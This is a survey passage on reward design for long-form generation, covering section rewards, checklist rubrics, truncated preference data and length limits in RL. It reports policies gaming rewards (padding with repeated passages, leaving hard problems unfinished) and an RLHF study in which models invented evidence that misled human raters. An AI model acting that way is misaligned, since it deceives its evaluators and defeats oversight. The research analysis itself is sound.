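In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. They used three rewards, each scoring the whole text. The writing reward comes from a reward model trained on human preferences. For the length reward, another model predicts a suitable word range from the request. A text within that range gets a reward of 1, and the reward shrinks the further the length is from the range. The format reward checks for a required structure and penalizes repeated passages.

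Wu and colleagues normalize each reward within the group of outputs and then average the three advantages, so that no reward dominates because of its scale. But normalization also gives trivial differences the same weight as large ones. Suppose the target length range starts at 2,700 words, three of four texts fall within it, and the fourth has 2,646 words. The length rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98, and the fourth text gets a length advantage of −1.73. If the other three texts are equally poorly written and the fourth is much better, its writing advantage is +1.73, which cancels its length advantage in the average.

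On 100 writing requests, the model's Elo rating, a score based on win rates, rose from about 200 to 668 during training. GPT-4o's rating was 947, so the model's expected win rate against it rose from about 1% to 17%. Letting the model plan before writing raised its rating to 1,221, and additional pretraining on books and articles raised it to 1,447, above DeepSeek-R1's 1,343.

These ratings came from Qwen2.5-72B, which the researchers also used to build the writing reward model, so the policy may have learned to produce text that this particular model rates highly. But GPT-4.1 also preferred the final model to six others, with win rates of at least 62%, and human raters preferred it to both of the models they compared it with.

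The policy also learned to exploit the rewards. It repeated passages with slight changes to reach the required length, used stock openings such as "Early morning", and inserted sophisticated words that added nothing. Stronger checks for repetition reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) also scores the whole text, but by comparing it with a reference text. The policy gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and after a win, its next text for that request is compared with a better reference. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised training on writing improved from 83.7 to 87.2 on WritingBench, which grades each text by criteria specific to the request. Whole-text rewards can therefore work for texts of several thousand words, even though they don't identify which parts were good.

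### A reward for each section

Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared section rewards with whole-report rewards in *Breaking the Long Horizon*. They split 1,378 reports on machine-generated topics, each with an outline of three to six sections, into 6,163 training examples, one per section. For each example, the policy gets the question, the outline, the section's title and the text of all earlier sections, then writes eight versions of the section.

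Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each of the eight versions of a section from 0 to 5 on adherence (whether it sticks to its title), coherence (whether it follows smoothly from the earlier text) and relevance (whether it answers the question). The reward is the average of the three scores, and GRPO compares the eight versions with one another. All eight continue the same text, so differences between their scores can't come from other sections.

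The table shows overall scores on DeepResearch Bench, out of 100. In the second row, the judge picked the best of eight reports from the untrained model.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
| No training, best of eight | 34.80 | 35.92 | 26.85 |
| One score per report | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
| One score per section | 34.55 | 36.48 | 29.55 |
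| Three criteria per section | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

With Qwen3-32B, the full method beat whole-report rewards by 2.8 points. About 0.5 points came from scoring sections instead of whole reports, and the rest from using three criteria instead of one overall score. With the two smaller models, each change contributed about half of the gain.

Xu and colleagues' comparison changed the judge's instructions as well as the size of the units it scored, although they say it isolates the effect of scoring smaller units. For the whole-report rewards, the judge rated usability, relevance and fluency, and saw a shortened version of the prompt. A cleaner test on Qwen3-8B summed the same section scores into one reward per report. This reached 34.16, so keeping the rewards separate added about 1.5 points.

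The researchers conclude from this test that the problem with whole-report rewards is credit assignment, not just noise, because the summed version did worse despite using more samples. But if sections don't affect one another, the other sections' scores average out over many reports, as in the example of yes-or-no choices. The test shows only that the extra samples weren't enough to average them out.

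The whole-report baseline was also weak, improving Qwen3-32B by only 0.2 points. In one run without a KL penalty, training collapsed after about 80 steps. The listed maximum sequence length for section training is 4,096 tokens, while whole reports average about 6,400. If the same limit applied to the baseline, its judge often scored unfinished reports.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the final reports. Xu and colleagues argue that any bias in the judge affects all methods equally, but a method that learns more effectively from a judge can also learn more of its quirks. When a Qwen model graded the Qwen3-8B reports instead, the lead over whole-report rewards shrank from 2.2 points to 1.2. Gemini's insight score rose from 22.7 before training to 29.6 after, while the Qwen judge's was 31.5 both before and after. The Qwen judge's overall score rose by 2.3 points, although none of its four component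 scores rose by more than 0.8, which is hard to explain if the overall score is an average of them.

Three people also ranked the reports on 100 questions without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred section training to whole-report training in 56% of comparisons and to no training in 60%, which is a small improvement. The published average ranks of 1.84, 2.41 and 2.72 can't be right, because they add up to 6.97 and the ranks of three reports must add up to 6. A model's average rank is 1 plus the probabilities that each of the other two beats it, so the percentages imply ranks of 1.84, 2.00 and 2.16, which are closer together than the published ones.

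Qwen3-8B did best with six sections per report, scoring 36.95, against 34.26 with two sections and 33.58 with ten. It scored slightly lower with eight sections than with ten, so some of the variation may be chance. The effect of each criterion is also unclear. When the researchers removed one criterion at a time, Qwen3-32B scored between 35.03 and 36.36, lower than it did with a single overall score per section.

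### Criteria for the whole text

*ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) splits the judgment by criterion only. A large model turns each writing request into a checklist of five or six items on average. If a user wants a plan for storing data on seven disks, one item is whether the plan uses the two smallest disks for booting, as the user specified. Another is whether it leaves room for expansion, which the user didn't mention but would probably want. Qwen3-8B reads the whole text and gives each item 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is the average of the checklist score and a length reward.

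This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's WritingBench score from 57.0 to 78.6, compared with 70.3 when the same judge gave overall scores. Some of this advantage may come from the checklists' similarity to WritingBench's own criteria. But on the 100 requests from the LongWriter-Zero experiments, where a judge compared whole texts, the checklist model won 58.3% of comparisons with six other models, while the model trained on overall scores won 43.7%. With Qwen3-4B, the gap was smaller (67.7% against 60.2%). Human raters also preferred the checklist version of Qwen3-4B.

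Chen and colleagues attribute the gain partly to a wider spread of scores. The checklist scores differed more between texts than the judge's overall scores, which were close together. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a wider spread doesn't by itself make its updates larger. But this division also magnifies the judge's errors when the scores are close together, so a wider spread helps if it reflects real differences in quality.

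*From General to Targeted Rewards* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses narrower criteria. For each topic, a model writes about 15 true-or-false questions, and a text's reward is the share that another model answers correctly after reading it. Training with DPO on these rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a similar test from 32.4 to 35.1, while training on general LLM judgments lowered it to 25.7. Because the reward only measures whether the text contains certain information, it doesn't penalize bad organization, repetition or false claims on matters that the questions don't cover.

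A model that writes a checklist may not know what readers value. Lv and colleagues used their experts' preferences between research reports to train a model that writes rubrics. For each question, this model writes a list of weighted criteria, and a judge scores both reports on each one. The reward is +1 if the weighted average score is higher for the report the experts preferred, and −1 otherwise. A language model's rating of the rubric itself adds a smaller reward.

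On pairs of reports not used in training, the learned rubrics ranked the preferred report higher 65.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% for a general rubric written by people. GPT-5 ranked it higher 60.8% of the time when it wrote a rubric for each question and 60.3% when it scored the reports directly, so writing out criteria helped little without training on human preferences.

The experts' agreement rates don't show how much the learned rubrics could still improve. Lv and colleagues treat the experts' 71.4% agreement with one another as a practical upper limit, which would put the rubrics close to the best possible result. That limit would be right if the experts always agreed on 43% of the pairs and guessed on the others. But if each expert instead picked the better report 83% of the time on every pair, a perfect judge would match the majority verdict in 92% of cases. Both assumptions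 predict that all three experts agree on 57% of the pairs, close to the 57.8% observed, so the data fit either one.

The learned rubrics made a larger difference in training than in ranking reports. A research agent scored 41.8 on DeepResearch Bench before training on rubrics, 42.9 after training with the general rubric, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with the learned ones. A modest advantage in ranking may add up over many updates. Language models graded these reports too, so it is less certain that people would see as large an improvement.

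Averaging over criteria lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. A report that meets five of six criteria perfectly but invents all its sources would score 83%. *Writer-R1* (2026), which also trains on rubrics, notes that the qualities of a text interact. Rubrics can also leave out important qualities. *POLARIS* (2026), a method for training a small model to write stories, therefore adds two catch-all categories to its 16 main ones.

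### Is a text the sum of its parts?

*SD-GRPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested separate rewards on outputs whose parts are independent. A model described three, five or seven unrelated photos in one output, and a program scored each description by its similarity to a human-written reference. One version of the training gave all tokens an advantage based on the average score, while the other gave each description's tokens an advantage based on that description's score. Both versions used the same scores, so this is a cleaner test of where to apply rewards than the comparison on reports. Separate rewards raised the smaller model's average score by 1.3 points with three photos and 2.5 with seven, and the larger model's by 1.5 and 2.8.

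When the model answered four questions about charts in one output, separate rewards raised accuracy by 1.0 to 3.2 points if it reasoned before each answer. Without reasoning, they changed accuracy by −1.7 to +1.9 points. Kim and colleagues expected larger gains with reasoning, because a wrongly assigned reward then affects more tokens.

The result changed when the parts depended on one another. Captions for scientific figures consist of several subcaptions that share a context. Here the researchers also tried a mixture, in which half of each token's advantage came from the subcaption and half from the whole caption. These are the scores for a model with 8 billion parameters:

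| Reward | Whole caption | Average subcaption |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Whole caption | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| Separate subcaptions | 0.418 | 0.411 |
| Half of each | 0.427 | 0.411 |

GPT-4o also preferred captions from the mixture to those from either reward alone. The captions were at most 1,024 tokens long, and each subcaption had a reference, which a new report or story doesn't have.

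Suppose that in an eight-chapter story, the heroine's brother drowns in chapter 2 and telephones her in chapter 5, and the story never explains how. Each chapter is good on its own, so a judge that reads one chapter at a time and gives each a 4.5 will give this story the same average as one without the contradiction. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that in machine-written fiction, contradictions about places came, on average, 31% of the story's length after the original fact, which is about two and a half chapters here. For contradictions about dates and times, the average was 29.7%. A judge that sees only the current chapter and the one before it would therefore miss many of these contradictions.

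The judge in the section-reward experiments reads all earlier sections, so it can detect that the brother is dead. If it lowers chapter 5's coherence score from 4.5 to 1.5, that chapter's reward falls by a full point, and training steers the policy toward versions without the phone call. Averaged over the whole story, the same penalty would be only an eighth of a point. But the judge's instructions cover smooth logic and natural transitions, not conflicting facts, and a chapter can read smoothly while contradicting an earlier one.

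Scoring in this order also penalizes only the later chapter for a contradiction. If the plot requires the brother to be alive, the better fix is to change chapter 2, but chapter 2's reward doesn't depend on what follows. For the same reason, an early section gets no credit for introducing ideas that improve later sections. During training, the earlier sections came from finished reports rather than from the policy, so the policy never had to continue from its own mistakes.

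*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes a checker that reads the story from the beginning but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages is in the chapters under review. It must also quote the text. This method finds contradictions between distant passages and ties each one to a specific passage, which would be useful for a section reward.

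When a judge scores each section alone, training can favor reports that repeat their best point in every section. Suppose a report's best point is that a drug trial had too few patients. If its five sections made different points, they might score 4.5, 4, 3.5, 3.5 and 3, an average of 3.7. Five versions of the strongest section would average 4.5. Scoring how well each section fits its title limits this, because a section on side effects would score poorly if it discussed only the number of patients.

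The judge also needs to see the earlier text and needs instructions to assess what the new section adds. One way to do this is to score the report after each section and reward the change. If the repetitive report scores 4.0 after the first section and then 4.2, 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9, the rewards are 4.0, +0.2, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. They add up to the final score of 3.9, as in potential-based shaping. This method requires a judge that can score unfinished reports precisely enough to detect differences of a tenth of a point.

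| Method | What the judge reads | Chapters that contradict each other | The same point in every section |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Zero | The whole text | Lowers the score if the reward model notices | The format reward penalizes close copies |
| ACE-RL | The whole text | Lowers the score if an item covers it | Lowers the score if an item covers it |
| True-or-false questions | The whole text | Matters only if it affects an answer | Matters only if information is missing |
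| SD-GRPO with separate rewards | One part and its reference | The later part doesn't match its reference | Repeated parts don't match their references |
| Section rewards | One section and all earlier ones | Can lower the later section's coherence | Can lower adherence to the title |

A judge that reads the whole text has the information to catch both faults, but it may miss them, and the penalty may be small. With a checklist of ACE-RL's average length, failing one item lowers the reward by about 9% of the maximum, and this penalty applies equally to all tokens. Comparing the text with references makes both faults easy to detect, but it also limits the policy to texts that resemble the references.

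Developers can also reward the parts of a text and the whole text in successive stages of training. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) first trains an agent on single actions, with separate rewards for planning the outline, retrieving sources, writing paragraphs and deciding when to stop. It then trains the agent on complete reports with a reward for overall quality. In this second stage, an outline that leads to repetition can lower the reward even if it looked good when the agent wrote it.

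## Shortening outputs before training

Judging a long text section by section takes many calls to a judge. Developers can instead truncate every output in a preference dataset and train the reward model on the beginnings. Truncation saves computation, and it may improve the reward model if the beginning shows which output is better and the rest is a distraction. It makes the reward model worse if the reason for the preference comes after the cut.

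### Training on the beginnings of answers

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tried this on widely used sets of preferences between chatbot answers. They kept the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of each answer's tokens and left the labels unchanged, so a label still recorded which complete answer was better. They then trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on the shortened pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The table shows total accuracy in percent:

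| Training data | Full answers | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

In SHP, people wrote the answers and chose between them. Qi and colleagues added this dataset to check that the pattern doesn't come from the way language models write.

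They also trained separate reward models on UltraFeedback's ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average accuracy was 88% with either full answers or half of each answer, 79.5% with a fifth and 70.5% with a tenth. For truthfulness, accuracy was 81% with a fifth of each answer and 64% with a tenth.

Cutting answers to a half or a third of their length made little difference to DPO either. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Skywork pairs and had GPT-4o compare its answers with a baseline model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions. The length-corrected win rate was 24.9% with full answers, 25.2% with half and 23.5% with a third. But training on full answers had added only 3.4 points to the model's original 21.5%. With a quarter of each answer, the win rate was 21.1%, slightly below the original.

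Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal in preference data lies mostly in the early tokens, and that later tokens add noise. As further evidence, they found that the per-token KL divergence between a DPO-trained model and its reference model was highest at the start of an answer and then fell. They also had the DPO model write only the first tokens and the reference model finish. For the same total divergence, a reward model scored these answers higher than answers from a blend of the two models.

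Divergence may also be low late in an answer because both models are continuing the same text. Once the opening has set the plan and the tone, the reference model is likely to continue much as the DPO model would. Low divergence shows that DPO changed the later tokens little, but they may still have needed changing. For example, if both models would make the same mistake in the last line of a proof, the divergence there would be close to zero.

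Qi and colleagues warn against relying on shortened data. They call the result "shallow alignment", which improves test scores but may move models further from what people value. They also acknowledge having no strong theory of which parts of an answer determine people's preferences.

### What the totals hide

RewardBench has four main sections. Chat contains ordinary requests, Chat-Hard contains trick questions and answers that differ subtly, Safety tests when a model should refuse, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code. The scores by section, again in percent, changed much more than the totals:

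| Training data | Section | Full answers | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Chat | 80.7 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| | Chat-Hard | 70.4 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| | Safety | 82.2 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 80.3 |
| | Reasoning | 70.4 | 77.7 | 81.0 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Chat | 79.5 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 76.4 |
| | Chat-Hard | 60.3 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 59.8 | 59.5 |
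| | Safety | 74.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 73.8 | 67.6 |
| | Reasoning | 70.6 | 69.0 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 56.5 |
| RLHFlow | Chat | 95.5 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 85.7 | 82.9 |
| | Chat-Hard | 45.2 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.3 |
| | Safety | 67.3 | 66.2 | 64.4 | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| | Reasoning | 59.8 | 83.7 | 78.9 | 62.5 | 57.2 |

With Skywork data cut to 40%, the total rose by half a point. Accuracy on Chat, the section closest to everyday chatbot use, fell by ten points, but a gain of almost 11 points in Reasoning made up for the loss.

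Even the half-point rise is doubtful. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), who introduced RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, calculate the overall score by averaging the section scores. A plain average of the four Skywork scores falls slightly, from 75.9% with full answers to 75.2% at the 40% cut. For UltraFeedback, the plain average rises from 71.1% to 72.4%, while the published total falls. Qi and colleagues don't explain how they calculated their totals, and the method determines whether each dataset's total rises or falls.

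Training on RLHFlow data improves the score by either calculation, but the whole gain comes from Reasoning, which rose by 24 points at half length. The average of the other three sections fell by about one point. In the mathematics half of Reasoning, the right answer is a reference solution written by a person, and the wrong one comes from a language model. A reward model that favors the style of machine-written solutions can therefore get most of these pairs wrong, however well it can judge mathematics. This may be why Lambert and colleagues found reward models with Reasoning scores as low as 35%, well below chance. If shortening the training data weakened this preference, the score could jump even if the model judged mathematics no better than before. Qi and colleagues don't give separate scores for mathematics and code, so this explanation is untested.

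They also report no repeated runs or error bars. The limited number of test questions alone gives the average of the four sections a standard error of about 0.9 points, more than the gain on Skywork. Differences between training runs would add to this error and may be large. Between the 40% and 33% cuts, the Reasoning score fell by 10 points with Skywork data and 16 with RLHFlow data. With Skywork data, it then rose by 4 points at the 25% cut. Changes in the usefulness of the text seem unlikely to explain such abrupt swings.

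The reward models in the experiment lost little overall accuracy on RewardBench when they trained on half of each answer. The evidence that shortening the answers improves the models is much weaker.

### Does the signal lie at the start?

A beginning can predict the better answer quite well even if the signal is spread evenly over the whole text. Suppose the difference in quality between two answers is the sum of many small, independent differences, equally large on average from the first sentence to the last. A perfect judge who sees only the first share c of both answers then picks the better complete answer with probability

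$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{c}$$

If the parts of an answer vary independently in quality, reading half of the text identifies the better of two answers 75% of the time, a quarter 67% and a tenth 60%. In real answers the parts are correlated, because a knowledgeable writer tends to be good throughout. If the quality difference between the two answers in the first half has a correlation of 0.5 with the difference in the second half, the first half alone identifies the better answer 83% of the time.

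Training can succeed with such labels. When the parts are independent, a quarter of the labels contradict the quality of the first halves, but the rest agree with it, so the reward model still learns to prefer better writing. It learns smaller gaps between scores and may need more examples. A reward model trained on beginnings can therefore reach good accuracy even if the signal is spread through the whole text.

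When Qi and colleagues shortened answers, they kept only the beginnings. They could have tested their explanation by also training reward models on the last half of each answer, which should do much worse if the signal lies at the start. One of their results suggests that later text is informative. When they used a DPO model's probabilities to predict which answer people preferred, the predictions became more accurate as they included more of each answer. If the later tokens added only noise, accuracy should have peaked early and then fallen.

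The beginning of an answer may also reveal which model wrote it. Some of RewardBench's Chat pairs set GPT-4 Turbo against Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, and a sentence or two may be enough to tell them apart. In reinforcement learning, the compared outputs come from the same policy, so this clue is missing. That leaves only differences in content, which can occur anywhere in the output.

People's reading habits could also concentrate the signal early in answers. If many of the people whose preferences make up a dataset skipped the later parts of answers, as de Langis and colleagues' raters did, their choices would depend mostly on the beginnings. A reward model could then predict those choices accurately from the beginnings alone, but the choices still wouldn't reflect errors at the end. SHP, which contains human answers and human preferences, can't be used to rule this out.

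Proportional cuts also preserve length bias. If one answer has 400 tokens and the other 300, keeping 40% of each leaves 160 and 120. The longer answer stays longer, so a reward model can still learn to prefer length. Cutting both answers after 100 tokens would remove this clue. In their formal definition, Qi and colleagues cut both answers at the same token, but they describe keeping a percentage of each in their training experiments.

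RewardBench's answers are also short. Half of one averages about 100 tokens, and a reader can often guess the rest. The second half of a 9,000-token report is 4,500 tokens long and may contain all of its results. These experiments don't show that a reward model trained on the first half of such reports could judge the second.

### Short training texts and long test texts

Developers could also train on short, complete answers. Huang and colleagues tested how well such training carries over to long texts. They built 30,000 preference pairs with much the same automatic procedure they had used for their benchmark, Long-form RewardBench, and divided the pairs into four groups by length. They trained classifiers and generative reward models on each group and tested them on the benchmark.

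The classifiers did about equally well whichever group they had trained on. The generative models tended to be more accurate after training on longer texts. Their accuracy also depended heavily on the underlying model, and those based on Qwen were much more accurate than those based on Llama.

The result for classifiers suggests that they don't need to train on long examples to score long texts. It is weaker support for truncation, because truncated answers lack the endings from which a classifier trained on short, complete answers can still learn that a wrong conclusion is bad. Classifiers that favor length also have an advantage on the benchmark, whatever they trained on. The groups may have differed in subject as well as length.

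Training only on short texts seems to hurt generative reward models. These models have to find the relevant passages in a long text and write a judgment about them, and they may need training on long texts to do this well. Neither team ran the most direct test, which would be to train a reward model on truncated answers and then check whether it detects errors near the end of long ones.

### When the cut removes the evidence

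A dispute over a 2024 study shows what can happen when truncation removes something the policy needs. The developers had shortened the policy's input, a story, rather than its output.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether RLHF makes wrong outputs harder for people to detect. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read stories roughly 5,000 tokens long, chose between two answers to a question, and wrote an argument for its choice. One version used a general reward model based on users' votes between chatbots, and another used a reward model trained on human judgments of such arguments. In a second task, a model wrote programs and got a reward if they passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

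After PPO training, 35 readers judged the arguments and ten students judged the programs. The readers had three minutes for each argument, with the story in front of them, though reading a whole story at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
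|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the models' outputs were hardly more correct. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented evidence that readers found more convincing. Wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test written by the students rating them. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't simply making less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

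Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this study and found a problem in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training program had cut every story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to determine the right answer, and for 86–89% of the questions it was not. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, without any of the story.

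The policy had little room to improve its accuracy. It started at about 52% and would reach only about 57% if it answered correctly whenever it had enough text and guessed otherwise. The reward model couldn't check the answers either, so the policy could gain more by making its arguments sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of the questions.

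They then gave both models the full stories, which required Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that could read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. They tested only the general reward model and didn't repeat the study with human raters.

In a further experiment with the new model and instructions, they shortened the policy's stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text prevented learning. With the original setup, they had reproduced a fall in accuracy as the reward rose, but that fall did not occur here. In their summary, they attribute the fall entirely to the missing text. But the text was missing in this experiment too, so the newer model or the new instructions must have made a difference.

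Their criterion is also stricter than the original claim. They looked for reward rising while accuracy fell, whereas Wen and colleagues mainly found that people approved more outputs although correctness barely changed. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance could still become more persuasive, and only another study with human raters could show whether it did.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional, meant to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source. They said they had neither asked for deception nor directly rewarded it. They added that common training software truncates texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

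The point about cost is reasonable, but the rest of the reply is less convincing. The original paper presents its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't discuss the shortened stories. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it leaves the story out of the policy's inputs too, so a reader would hardly notice that the reward model never sees it. A person who has the story and three minutes can check a quotation or search for a name, which a reward model without the story can't do. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in the earlier research cited in the reply had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

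Truncation affects the results for programs less. The training code cut off the ends of about a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But most descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running the programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the programming experiments, but they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect. These experiments remain the better evidence that RLHF can make errors harder for people to find. The story experiments mainly show that a policy can't learn to answer correctly when neither it nor its judge has the necessary text.

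### Errors that come last

Qi and colleagues illustrate the idea of cutting off the ends of answers by asking whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Each answer gives its verdict in the first sentence, so the rest adds little. This isn't true of a model that reasons before giving its verdict. In Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment, the policy wrote its argument and then chose A or B in the final line, so any of Qi and colleagues' cuts would have removed the choice.

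Suppose two 40-line proofs are identical except for the last line, where one divides by a quantity that could be zero. A reward model that is given both in full can learn to score the sound proof higher. If developers keep only the first half of each proof, the two texts are the same and get the same score. The predicted probability that the sound proof is preferred then stays at 50% whatever the model's parameters are, so this pair has no effect on training.

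Shortening can do more damage when the two outputs in a pair begin differently. Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs, the proof with the clearer beginning is correct, and that in the other 20 it fails in the last line. A reward model trained only on the beginnings learns that the clearer one wins 80% of the time and scores it about 1.4 points higher. It therefore scores the failed proof higher in all 20 of those pairs, but a test made up of pairs like the first 80 would show no errors. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write clear beginnings and would not be penalized for a wrong last line.

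Many reasoning mistakes come early in a solution. In the failed solutions from *Save the Good Prefix*, the first error came about a third of the way in on average, so the first half of a solution will often include it, but the first quarter often won't. Shortening a long text is more likely to remove a contradiction, because a reader needs both passages to notice it. Suppose the two passages are always 31% of the story apart, the average *Lost in Stories* found for contradictions about places, and the original fact is equally likely to appear anywhere that leaves room for the contradiction. Then only 28% of these contradictions lie entirely within the first half.

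A report can also be accurate until its conclusion. Suppose that in a drug trial, 44 of the 400 patients given the drug died, as did 48 of the 400 given a placebo. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the report concludes that the drug saves lives. If the conclusion comes at the end, a 40% cut removes it, and the reward model gets only the background and a sound description of the methods. If the report opens with a summary, the cut keeps the claim but removes the numbers that show it is unsupported. The reward model then has to judge the claim by how convincing it sounds, like the one that judged arguments about stories it had never been given.

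## Reinforcement learning on very long sequences

In mathematics, a program can score a solution by comparing its last line with a known answer. The program ignores everything before that line, so a solution of 30,000 tokens is as easy to score as one of 300. These rewards let developers train models on reasoning much longer than people or reward models can reliably judge.

### What an automatic check covers

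*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and −1 otherwise. Like DeepSeek, its developers avoided a learned reward model. Instead, a program compares the model's answer with the correct one. This can fail if the program can't parse an answer, so the developers had a language model rewrite the questions to have whole-number answers. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

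A few wrong answer keys seem to do little harm. In an experiment from the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), adding hard problems with less reliable answers slowed early progress slightly but made almost no difference over the first 900 training steps.

Code is harder to check, because a correct program may print its result in an unexpected format. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, replaced a strict checker with one that tolerates differences in format, and test accuracy rose faster. They also take the new checker's higher scores as a sign that it is more accurate, but a checker that accepted wrong programs would give higher scores too.

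The main weakness of these checks is how little they cover. Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Own Solutions* that a successful run may contain redundant steps and mistakes that the model later repaired, and that two successful runs may contradict each other. A check on an agent's final result can also miss harm done along the way, such as a deleted file.

Updates also remain noisy, and GRPO still provides no learning signal when every output in a group gets the same score. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each problem in two common training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other had both right and wrong solutions. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight solutions right in 43% of groups.

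### When an output reaches the length limit

An output that stops at the length limit usually has no final answer, so the check counts it as a failure even if the reasoning was sound. This makes the check inaccurate for these outputs and, because only long outputs are affected, biased against length. *PAEC* (2026) describes this as an implicit selection pressure. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, about a tenth of its policy's outputs were cut off at the start of training, and fewer later.

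The Skywork report splits the average reward into two factors:

$$\text{average reward} = P(\text{finished}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{finished})$$

If a policy finishes 60% of its outputs and gets 70% of those right, its average reward is 0.42. If it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, the average is 0.54, so training favors the second policy although its finished answers are less accurate. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model changed in this way during its first 100 training steps, when the overall reward rose but accuracy on finished outputs fell sharply. Initially, about 40% of its outputs were unfinished at the limit of roughly 8,000 tokens. Accuracy may have fallen because solutions to hard problems started to fit within the limit and so entered the average, rather than because the model reasoned worse.

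Developers can also leave unfinished outputs out of the update, which they call masking. When the DAPO developers added this to plain GRPO, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 30% to 36%. In Skywork's experiments with masking, however, accuracy on finished outputs rose, but so did the share of unfinished outputs, and overall accuracy fell. The Skywork team calls this a form of reward hacking. A wrong answer still brought a penalty but an unfinished one did not, so on hard problems the policy could score higher by never finishing. When the team tested the models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, masking had made no difference to accuracy.

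These results may differ because a different share of outputs reached the length limit. DAPO allowed up to 20,480 tokens, and if few outputs were that long, masking mainly removed unfair penalties. When 40% of outputs are unfinished, masking removes much of the incentive to finish. Neither team tested this explanation.

Li and colleagues mask a random subset of unfinished outputs, but never those whose last 128 tokens repeat the previous 128. In their coding experiments, accuracy rose quickly and then fell when they masked every unfinished output, but was more stable and ended higher with partial masking. Their full method, which includes other changes, raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 16.1% to 23.3% on the LiveCodeBench coding test. Doubling the length limit at test time raised its score to 24.0%, but didn't help models trained with GRPO or a version of DAPO.

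DAPO's other solution is a penalty that grows gradually near the limit:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - L}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < L \le 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A correct solution of 18,432 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. One that finishes just within the limit gets about 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. Adding this length penalty raised AIME accuracy from 38% to 41%.

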